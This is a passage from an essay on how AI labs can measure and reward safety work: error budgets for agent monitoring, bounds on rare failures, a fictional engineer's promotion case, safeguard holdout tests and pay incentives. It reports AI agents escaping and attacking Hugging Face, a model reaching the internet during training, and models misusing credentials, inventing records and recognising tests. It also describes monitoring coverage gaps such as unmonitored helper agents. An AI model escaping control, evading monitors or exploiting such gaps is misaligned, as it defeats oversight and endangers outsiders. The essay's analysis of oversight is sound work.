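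OpenAI said its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored, though this varied a lot between kinds of work. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" would be right only if OpenAI monitored all of its models' activity. If it monitored half, the figure would be about 10% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company didn't disclose what share it monitored.

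On this estimate, Hanna's lab would save little computing power by leaving 500 runs unmonitored. If each run uses one unit of computing power, monitoring all 100,000 takes 20,000 units and monitoring 99.5% of them takes 19,900. The budget mainly allows for broken connections and forgotten tools, which take an engineer's time to fix.

By September, OpenAI had added monitoring for outside customers who used Astra with tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company was by then monitoring its most capable models in "most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal setting that involved tools.

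An SLO would replace "most" with a number. At present, readers can't tell whether "most" means 60% or 99%, or whether OpenAI counts settings or individual runs. The promise about internal use with tools is clearer, because a single unmonitored run would break it. But nobody can maintain 100% coverage forever, so OpenAI would still need a rule for what to do when it falls short.

OpenAI uses something stricter than an error budget for some of its riskiest work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt instruction. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models stops automatically. A safeguard failure therefore causes an outage that researchers notice at once, so the engineer who keeps Control Room working is about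 as visible as Maya.

OpenAI has also published some response times. When it replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, a model used a configuration error to reach the internet during training. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

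These times are encouraging, but the people who built the new monitoring already knew how the Hugging Face attack had happened, and the September case is a single incident. An SLO would commit OpenAI to meeting such a time for, say, 95% of serious alerts, including those on a Sunday night.

After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. As in August, leaders decided to pause only after something had gone wrong, whereas Maya's launches stop under a rule everyone has already agreed to. An engineer who notices a smaller gap in monitoring may still have to persuade leaders that it justifies a pause.

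OpenAI came closer to such a rule on 29 September, when it proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set "blocking thresholds". They should also have an alert system that calls a person and automatically pauses the affected run before it does harm.

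A blocking threshold works much like an SLO if developers set the number in advance. For example, a lab could stop training a model that recognises more than 10% of its tests. But the newspaper's account includes neither a threshold figure nor a period over which to count, and the guidelines don't cover models already in use. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

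### Three million clean runs

Maya's outages are frequent, brief and easy to count. But even a strict-sounding SLO gives very little information about a failure so rare that the lab has never seen one.

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of runs, and one run has no influence on another. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record can't rule out every rate above zero, but we can find the rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

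(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. The result is called the 95% upper bound. After 100 clean runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and after 100,000 it could be as high as 3 in 100,000.

To claim a rate below one in a million, the lab therefore needs three million clean runs. At 100,000 runs a month, that takes two and a half years. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had moved on to GPT-6.2 by November, so a lab would probably have replaced its model many times before it finished the runs. An old model's record is some evidence about its successor, but the formula only holds if the failure rate stays the same.

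Even a large test can't confirm that a kind of misbehaviour is extremely rare. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Those flags were evidently common enough to compare, but if a worse kind of misbehaviour had never appeared in those tasks, the upper bound on its rate would still be about 1 in 18,000.

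Runs often aren't independent, either. If agents work in groups of 100 that copy one another's behaviour, three million runs contain only 30,000 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The bound also rises if the monitor misses failures. A monitor that catches half of them would have to cover six million runs without an alert to support a bound of 1 in a million.

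Attackers are a bigger problem because they don't choose requests at random. A filter that has safely handled three million ordinary requests might fail on one that an attacker spent a week designing.

In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI accepts much of this. It says that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use, and that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. It therefore also uses AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. The search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use, so a lab can't use the result as a measured failure rate to set an error budget.

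### Permission to fail

An error budget also sets how much people may break. McCoy and Forsgren write that downtime becomes "an accepted and expected part of innovation", and that teams can spend the budget on releasing features as fast as possible. In slides from a 2015 conference, Google similarly recommends budgets as a way to take "thoughtful risks". This makes sense for a chatbot that is down for half an hour, because its users can come back later.

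An error budget makes less sense when the failure could hurt someone. Suppose Hanna's lab has 300 unmonitored runs left in its budget on the 28th of the month, and a product team wants to try a new tool before connecting it to the monitor. The trial needs 200 runs, so the team can argue that it is within budget. But outsiders whose data the agent might steal never agreed to the budget, and they gain nothing from an earlier launch.

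The lab could state in its policy that the budget covers only accidental gaps, and that anyone who turns off the monitor on purpose has broken the rules even if 499 runs remain. Staff would still have a reason to hide or misclassify gaps, as with any target that can stop a launch. Thurgood's policy partly accounts for this by requiring the team to work on reliability if misclassified errors kept the service within budget.

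Some failures are so catastrophic that a lab can't budget for even one. Setting the budget at zero would help little, because the policy would stop launches only after a catastrophe had happened.

### Which safety work suits a budget?

Error budgets suit safeguards that operate many times a month and whose failures staff can count and repair. The targets below are invented.

| Safety work | Possible target | Does a budget help? |
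|---|---|---|
| Keeping agents monitored | Monitor 99.5% of runs | Yes, if the lab counts the runs independently |
| Answering serious alerts | Start reviewing 95% within 15 minutes | Yes, with drills when real alerts are few |
| Limiting false alarms | Flag at most 0.1% of harmless runs | Yes, alongside a target for detection |
| Preventing a catastrophe | – | No, the failure is too rare and may be irreversible |
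| Open research | – | No, nobody knows in advance what success looks like |

The false alarm rate may be the most useful addition for Hanna. Suppose 10 of the lab's 100,000 monthly runs contain serious misbehaviour, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Responders then get about 1,000 false alarms a month, or 33 a day. At half an hour each, these take 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time people. Tired responders may also start closing alerts without reading them. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms a month, a large achievement that would not show up in a review that counted only prevented attacks.

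She could also reach that target by making the monitor less sensitive, so the lab has to check that it still catches staged attacks.

Meeting all three targets doesn't show that a catastrophe has become unlikely, because a monitor can check every run and still miss the dangerous one. But the targets would at least give the people who keep the monitor running a fair record of their work, which reviewers could judge separately from whether the monitor checks for the right things.

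Researchers working on that question need a different kind of review. If a lab required a researcher to finish 95% of her experiments on time, she could meet the target by choosing easy ones. A failed idea may also save her colleagues months of work, so counting it against an error budget makes no sense.

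## How could a review give safety work its due?

An error budget can show that Hanna keeps her monitor running, but it gives her no credit for noticing something nobody had thought to monitor. Suppose she finds such a gap in February. The lab's agents can start helper agents to share their work, but the monitor covers only the agent that started them. About 3,000 of the lab's 100,000 monthly runs use helpers. These runs count as monitored under the lab's target, even though the helpers are not.

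Hanna closes the gap in six weeks and applies for promotion that summer. She and her packet are fictional, but a lab could ask for everything in the packet.

### Hanna's promotion packet

The packet opens with a note Hanna wrote on 12 February, before starting the repair. In it she explained that a helper agent with internet access could steal a customer's password or attack another company, and that the lab might learn of it only when the victim complained. Three people then separately estimated the chance of a serious incident of this kind within a year. Hanna put it at 4%, a security engineer on another team at 2%, and a product manager at 0.5%. The date matters because once she had fixed the gap, Hanna would have a reason to remember it as more dangerous than it was.

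The packet then reports a test of the repair. A tester from another department staged 60 incidents in which a helper did something forbidden but harmless, such as copying a fake password. Hanna never saw the list of incidents. Responders stopped none of the 60 before the repair and 42 (70%) after it. With so few tests, the true share could plausibly be between 57% and 80%, and real incidents may be harder to stop than staged ones. The packet also discloses that the repair causes about 40 extra false alarms a month.

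The third part is a page by a senior security engineer whose prospects don't depend on any launch. He explains why the work was hard. Agents could start helpers in eleven ways, and patching each one would have left the lab exposed as soon as someone added a twelfth, so Hanna moved the monitoring into the one program that every helper needs in order to start. He also writes that her 4% looks high. A manager from billing couldn't have worked out either point on her own, but she can follow both in five minutes.

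Four other teams now use Hanna's version, and two of them switched before the lab required it. Those two are better evidence of its value because they chose it freely. Reviewers shouldn't expect everyone to show that other teams adopted their work, though, since some repairs are to a system that only one team uses.

### How much harm did she prevent?

The expected harm avoided in a year is the fall in the probability of an incident multiplied by the loss an incident would cause. Hanna's packet gives three estimates of this figure. The lowest assumes that the repair would stop only 40% of real incidents, in case the staged ones were too easy.

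| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance before the repair | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
| Share of incidents the repair stops | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| Yearly chance after the repair | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Loss from one incident, including to outsiders | $2 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| Expected harm avoided per year | $4,000 | $280,000 | $6.4 million |

The highest figure is 1,600 times the lowest. That overstates the uncertainty a little, because the three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If they are independent, the range is still a factor of roughly 160. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the size of the loss, which Hanna's tests can't measure.

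Reviewers can still use the estimate to ask whether the work was worth doing. Say her six weeks cost the lab $60,000. Using the middle figures, the repair lowers the yearly chance of an incident by 1.4 percentage points, so it pays for itself within a year if an incident would cost more than about $4.3 million. A manager can reasonably judge whether an agent that attacks another company would do that much damage.

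The estimate is no use for ranking people. Suppose Maya's staged releases are expected to save between $50,000 and $900,000 a year, with a middle figure of $210,000. Reviewers who compared the middle figures in a calibration meeting would rank Hanna first, though either woman could easily have prevented more harm. A colleague who works on biological weapons risks could rank above both for a mediocre repair, because the potential losses in that field are so large. If larger estimated losses earned better ratings, people would soon inflate their estimates. Reviewers should therefore rate how well Hanna judged the hazard, how hard the repair was and whether it works, and use the dollar range only to check that the problem was worth her time.

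### Forecasts, near misses and planted tests

Reviewers can't tell from a quiet year whether Hanna's 4% forecast was right. But she can also forecast common events, such as whether a known trick will get past her filter this month, and reviewers can check many of these forecasts against what happened.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose Hanna gives 50 events a 10% chance each, and five of them happen. Her score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. A colleague who exaggerated and wrote 50% every time would score 0.25. Hanna's good score doesn't prove that she can judge rare events, but a bad one would be a decent reason to discount her 4% estimate.

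Near misses can support the forecast too. Suppose Hanna searches a year of old computer records and finds 14 cases in which a helper tried to use a password it hadn't been given, all without harm. If one such attempt in 500 would lead to a serious incident, 14 a year imply a yearly chance of about 2.8%. The 1 in 500 is a guess, but her colleagues can argue about it. But the lab should keep the number of near misses out of her bonus, for the same reason that BP shouldn't have paid people for a low injury rate.

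Planted tests like the 60 staged incidents work best when someone else chooses them and the responders don't know when to expect them. The lab should also repeat them six months later to see whether the repair lasted.

### When may a lab withhold a safeguard?

The most direct way to measure a safeguard's effect is to leave a small random group without it. Because chance decides who is in the group, any large difference in harm must come from the safeguard. Product teams already earn credit this way. Statsig, which sells software for such experiments, says in its blog post *Don't be a Holdout holdout* that most teams on Facebook's core app keep new features from 1–5% of users and measure the combined effect of six months of launches, a period that matches their performance reviews.

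Meta, Facebook's owner, also does this with safety measures. According to its page *Integrity holdouts*, the company temporarily leaves a small share of rule-breaking posts alone to see what its enforcement achieves, then acts on those posts too. One version of the page limits the delay to 7 days, while Meta's version of 9 March 2026 allows 28. The company never delays action on severe violations, such as images of child exploitation.

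In 2021, TikTok withheld a safeguard from far more people, about 15 million. It changed its algorithm to stop showing users streams of harmful videos on one theme, but left 10% of its US users on the old version. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) describes a confidential company document about the test. Chase Nasca, who was 16 when he died by suicide in February 2022, was one of the users left on the old version. According to the document, the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design", though nobody can know whether it would have saved him.

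The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* reports that the test lasted up to a year. TikTok's document recommended a group of less than 1% and a seven-day limit. A former leader of the company's safety team said A/B tests are common, but this one should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. TikTok called the test routine and said it had since refined its methods.

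Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), the two senators who demanded an explanation from TikTok, still accepted some testing, writing that "testing for effectiveness is common practice". They objected to TikTok including minors and trying to find out how the safeguard affected engagement. The aim of measuring engagement may also explain the size of the group. If a harm affects 1% of users, a group of 15,000 is enough to measure the rate to within about 0.16 percentage points, but detecting a small change in how often people open an app takes a much larger group.

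A lab should never withhold a safeguard that it has good reason to think prevents serious or irreversible harm, and it should leave children out of any test that withholds safeguards. For milder harms, the group should be as small and the test as short as the measurement allows, and someone outside the product team should approve the test beforehand and be able to stop it. Doctors may give some patients the older of two treatments when they don't yet know which is better. Hanna's staged incidents have already shown that her repair works, so her lab can't justify withholding it on those grounds, or to strengthen her promotion packet.

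The lab loses little evidence about the worst harms under this limit, because those harms are too rare to show up in a small group. For common harms, it can often get the same information more safely. It can run the old and new filters on every request, act on whichever result is stricter, and count how often they disagree. If a safeguard can't reach everyone on the same day, the lab can choose the order at random and compare early users with late ones, without making anyone wait longer than necessary.

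### A criterion, a ladder and an outside reviewer

Better packets won't help much if the people who read them have no reason to care about safety. One remedy is to add safety to everyone's review, as Microsoft did in 2024. INPO, the US nuclear operators' standards body, similarly defines a nuclear safety culture partly as a commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". Between 2011 and 2013, staff of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, worked with the industry in public workshops to agree on a common description of such a culture.

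In the NRC's description, leaders make sure that "incentives, sanctions, and rewards are aligned with safety policies" and reward people who identify and raise safety issues. Under this standard, a worker can earn credit for raising a problem without proving that it would have led to an accident, which would suit Hanna well. But the wording is so general that a plant could probably satisfy it with an annual award, without changing anyone's pay. Every engineer could also find something to write under "safety", as with Microsoft's criterion.

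A separate career ladder would let reviewers compare Hanna with a written description of good safeguard maintenance, rather than with engineers who launch features. Google's reliability engineers have a ladder of this kind. It could become a second-class career, with fewer senior posts and slower promotion, but a lab could catch this early by publishing promotion rates for both ladders. Product engineers may also decide that safety is now somebody else's job, and a separate ladder wouldn't help the product engineer who spots a flaw in a colleague's feature.

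The third option is to take the decision away from people whose launches Hanna might delay. An internal Facebook document, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, shows the risk of giving people with other aims a say. It complains that the communications and public policy teams often blocked changes to rules and algorithms when those changes could harm powerful political figures. Those teams were presumably doing their jobs, which weren't to reduce harm to users.

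Distant reviewers also make mistakes, as Lynch found when a committee of strangers at Google couldn't see what his repairs were worth. It would probably work best if Hanna's manager described the work and outsiders made the decision, with help from an expert like the one in her packet. Labs may be short of such experts. David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee who compared labs with nuclear plants, wrote that in his three and a half years at the company he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Zvi quotes the passage in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that, to his knowledge, Anthropic and Google don't hire such people either. An engineer with 20 years in nuclear safety would have to learn about AI, but she would already know how to judge work that leaves no visible result.

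### Boeing's safety bonus

Boards can also tie executives' pay to safety, on the theory that executives will then ask about safety and make their managers ask too. Boeing, for example, revised its bonuses after a panel blew off one of its 737 MAX 9 aircraft in flight in January 2024. Boeing's 2026 statement to shareholders describes a single company-wide score, introduced in 2025, that sets the annual bonus for executives and more than 100,000 other employees. An operational scorecard that tracks safety goals makes up 20% of that score. The company can also reclaim pay in some cases where misconduct or negligence makes its products less safe.

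The 2025 bonus was 131% of target. Boeing reports that rework on its aircraft fell by 60%, but the bonus may have had little to do with that, because the company also had a new chief executive and a regulator closely involved in decisions about its production rate.

Other results can easily outweigh a safety component as small as 20%. Executives who score zero on the scorecard and 150% on everything else still get a bonus of 120% of target. Boeing had also included safety and quality measures in its bonus score since 2021, so executives already had some financial reason to care about safety when the panel came off.

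The accident did cost executives money, but through a different part of their pay. Boeing's 2023 performance shares paid nothing because the company missed its cash targets. Boeing blames this mainly on the production slowdown after the accident, a strike and trouble with its defence contracts. Executives therefore lost pay more visibly under a purely financial measure than under the safety scorecard. This happened only because the failure was public and expensive for Boeing. An AI lab's executives would not lose pay in this way over a harm that fell on outsiders or that nobody traced back to the lab.

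### Credit for stopping a launch

The last option is to recognise people who stop a launch for good reasons. This matters particularly under "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. OpenAI relies heavily on this approach, according to Robinson's essay as reported in The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. An engineer who stops a release can show reviewers only a prediction, not a fault that everyone saw and the engineer then repaired.

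Managers can't judge that prediction by what happens next. Suppose a two-week delay costs $3 million and might prevent an accident that would cost $200 million. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above 1.5%. When the chance is just above that, more than 98 out of 100 sensible delays will turn out to have been unnecessary. A manager who counted those as mistakes would soon discourage the team from delaying anything.

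A review should therefore ask what the engineer knew on the day, whether she considered the downsides of delay and whether she suggested a quicker way to make the launch safe. The nuclear wording about rewarding people who raise issues supports this, but such praise often doesn't last. A lab may thank someone for stopping a launch in May and call her "difficult to work with" in December. The lab could check whether this happens by looking up the next two ratings of everyone who has stopped a launch.

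### What outside rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI directly addresses incentives at AI labs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign promise to promote a "healthy risk culture".

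One of the Code's seven examples of what indicates such a culture is that a company gives the people who assess and reduce serious risks suitable incentives and enough independence. The aim is to keep their assessments unbiased and stop them from taking too many risks. The passage doesn't mention promotion or pay. Because this indicator is only an example, a lab could sign the Code and point to others, such as a staff survey, without changing its promotion rules.

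Another example, which does mention reviews, is that a company shouldn't retaliate, including through demotion or "negative evaluations", against people who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true. That could protect someone who goes to a regulator, but it wouldn't help Hanna if she told only her manager. It also wouldn't give anyone credit for good work.

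Other parts of the Code could help her indirectly. A large company can show that it has assigned responsibility properly by putting a senior executive who doesn't also run research or products in charge of monitoring these risks. If safety staff reported to that executive, someone independent of launches would have a say in their reviews. The Code also asks companies to give the people responsible for these risks enough computing power, which Jan Leike complained of lacking at OpenAI.

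American state laws do less to address incentives. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic has been circulating. By his account, the bill would stop states from requiring labs to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents, and would undo most of the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. None of the duties he lists concerns promotion or pay. California's law, in force since January 2026, also forbids labs to retaliate against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, which protects those staff but does not reward them.

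It's unclear whether any audit standard or safety index examined promotion or pay in 2026, but a new standard could. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their own standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its auditors could ask for promotion rates by type of work, and companies might agree more readily if the auditors published only the totals.

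### Would mandatory gates work better?

Some people would rather rely on gates, such as a test that a model must pass before release. A gate constrains careless engineers as well as careful ones, and it takes effect at once, whereas a new promotion rule may take years to change who runs the company. This argument is strong for the worst hazards, and a lab that could adopt only one of the two should choose the gate.

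But Hanna's lab already had a gate that allowed agents new tools only while 99.5% of runs were monitored. It didn't cover the helper agents because nobody had thought of them when writing the rule. Someone has to notice what a gate misses, and a manager can't order an employee to notice it. Gates also need people to maintain them, as OpenAI's new controls do.

Zvi goes further, arguing that determined people can game any set of rules, so without a strong safety culture "there is no hope". That seems too pessimistic about automatic controls, since a system that cuts off a model's output when its monitor fails will do so whatever the staff believe. Incentives matter more when a gate depends on someone's judgement about, for example, whether a test was hard enough.

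### Would it reward obstruction?

A lab that rewards caution might also get people who object to everything, since they would bear little of the cost of delay and nobody could prove them wrong. This is a serious worry, and a lab that simply counted objections would encourage such behavior. The engineer in the $3 million example should get no credit for a two-week delay over a 0.1% risk, because the delay would save only $200,000 on average. Someone who regularly predicts disaster will also build up a poor forecasting record, if the lab asks her to forecast events common enough to check.

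Claims of prevented harm would still tend to be exaggerated, but so would product claims. In Statsig's example, a shopping app adds ten features that each appear to raise revenue by 2%, yet together they may raise it by only 12%. Reviewers can check safety claims in a similar way, because several people together can't prevent more harm than there was to prevent. On the middle figures, the expected harm from the helper agents was $400,000 a year. If Hanna claims to have prevented $280,000 of that and three colleagues who worked on the same hazard claim $200,000 each, the total is $880,000, more than twice the expected harm. The four would then have to agree on who did what before any of their packets went to the reviewers.
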